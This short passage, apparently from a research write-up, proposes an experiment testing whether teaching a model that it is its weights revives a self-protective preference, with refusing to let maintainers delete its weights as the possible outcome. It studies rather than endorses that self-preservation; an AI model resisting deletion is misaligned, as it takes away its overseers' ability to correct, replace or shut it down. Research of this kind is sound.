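A further experiment could test whether the self-concept results come from an old preference that a new belief redirects. Researchers would first train a model until its choices showed no tendency to protect itself, then teach it that it is its weights. If it still let maintainers delete its weights, it would have gained the belief without the preference. If it began to refuse, teaching it what it is would have been enough to restore the preference.
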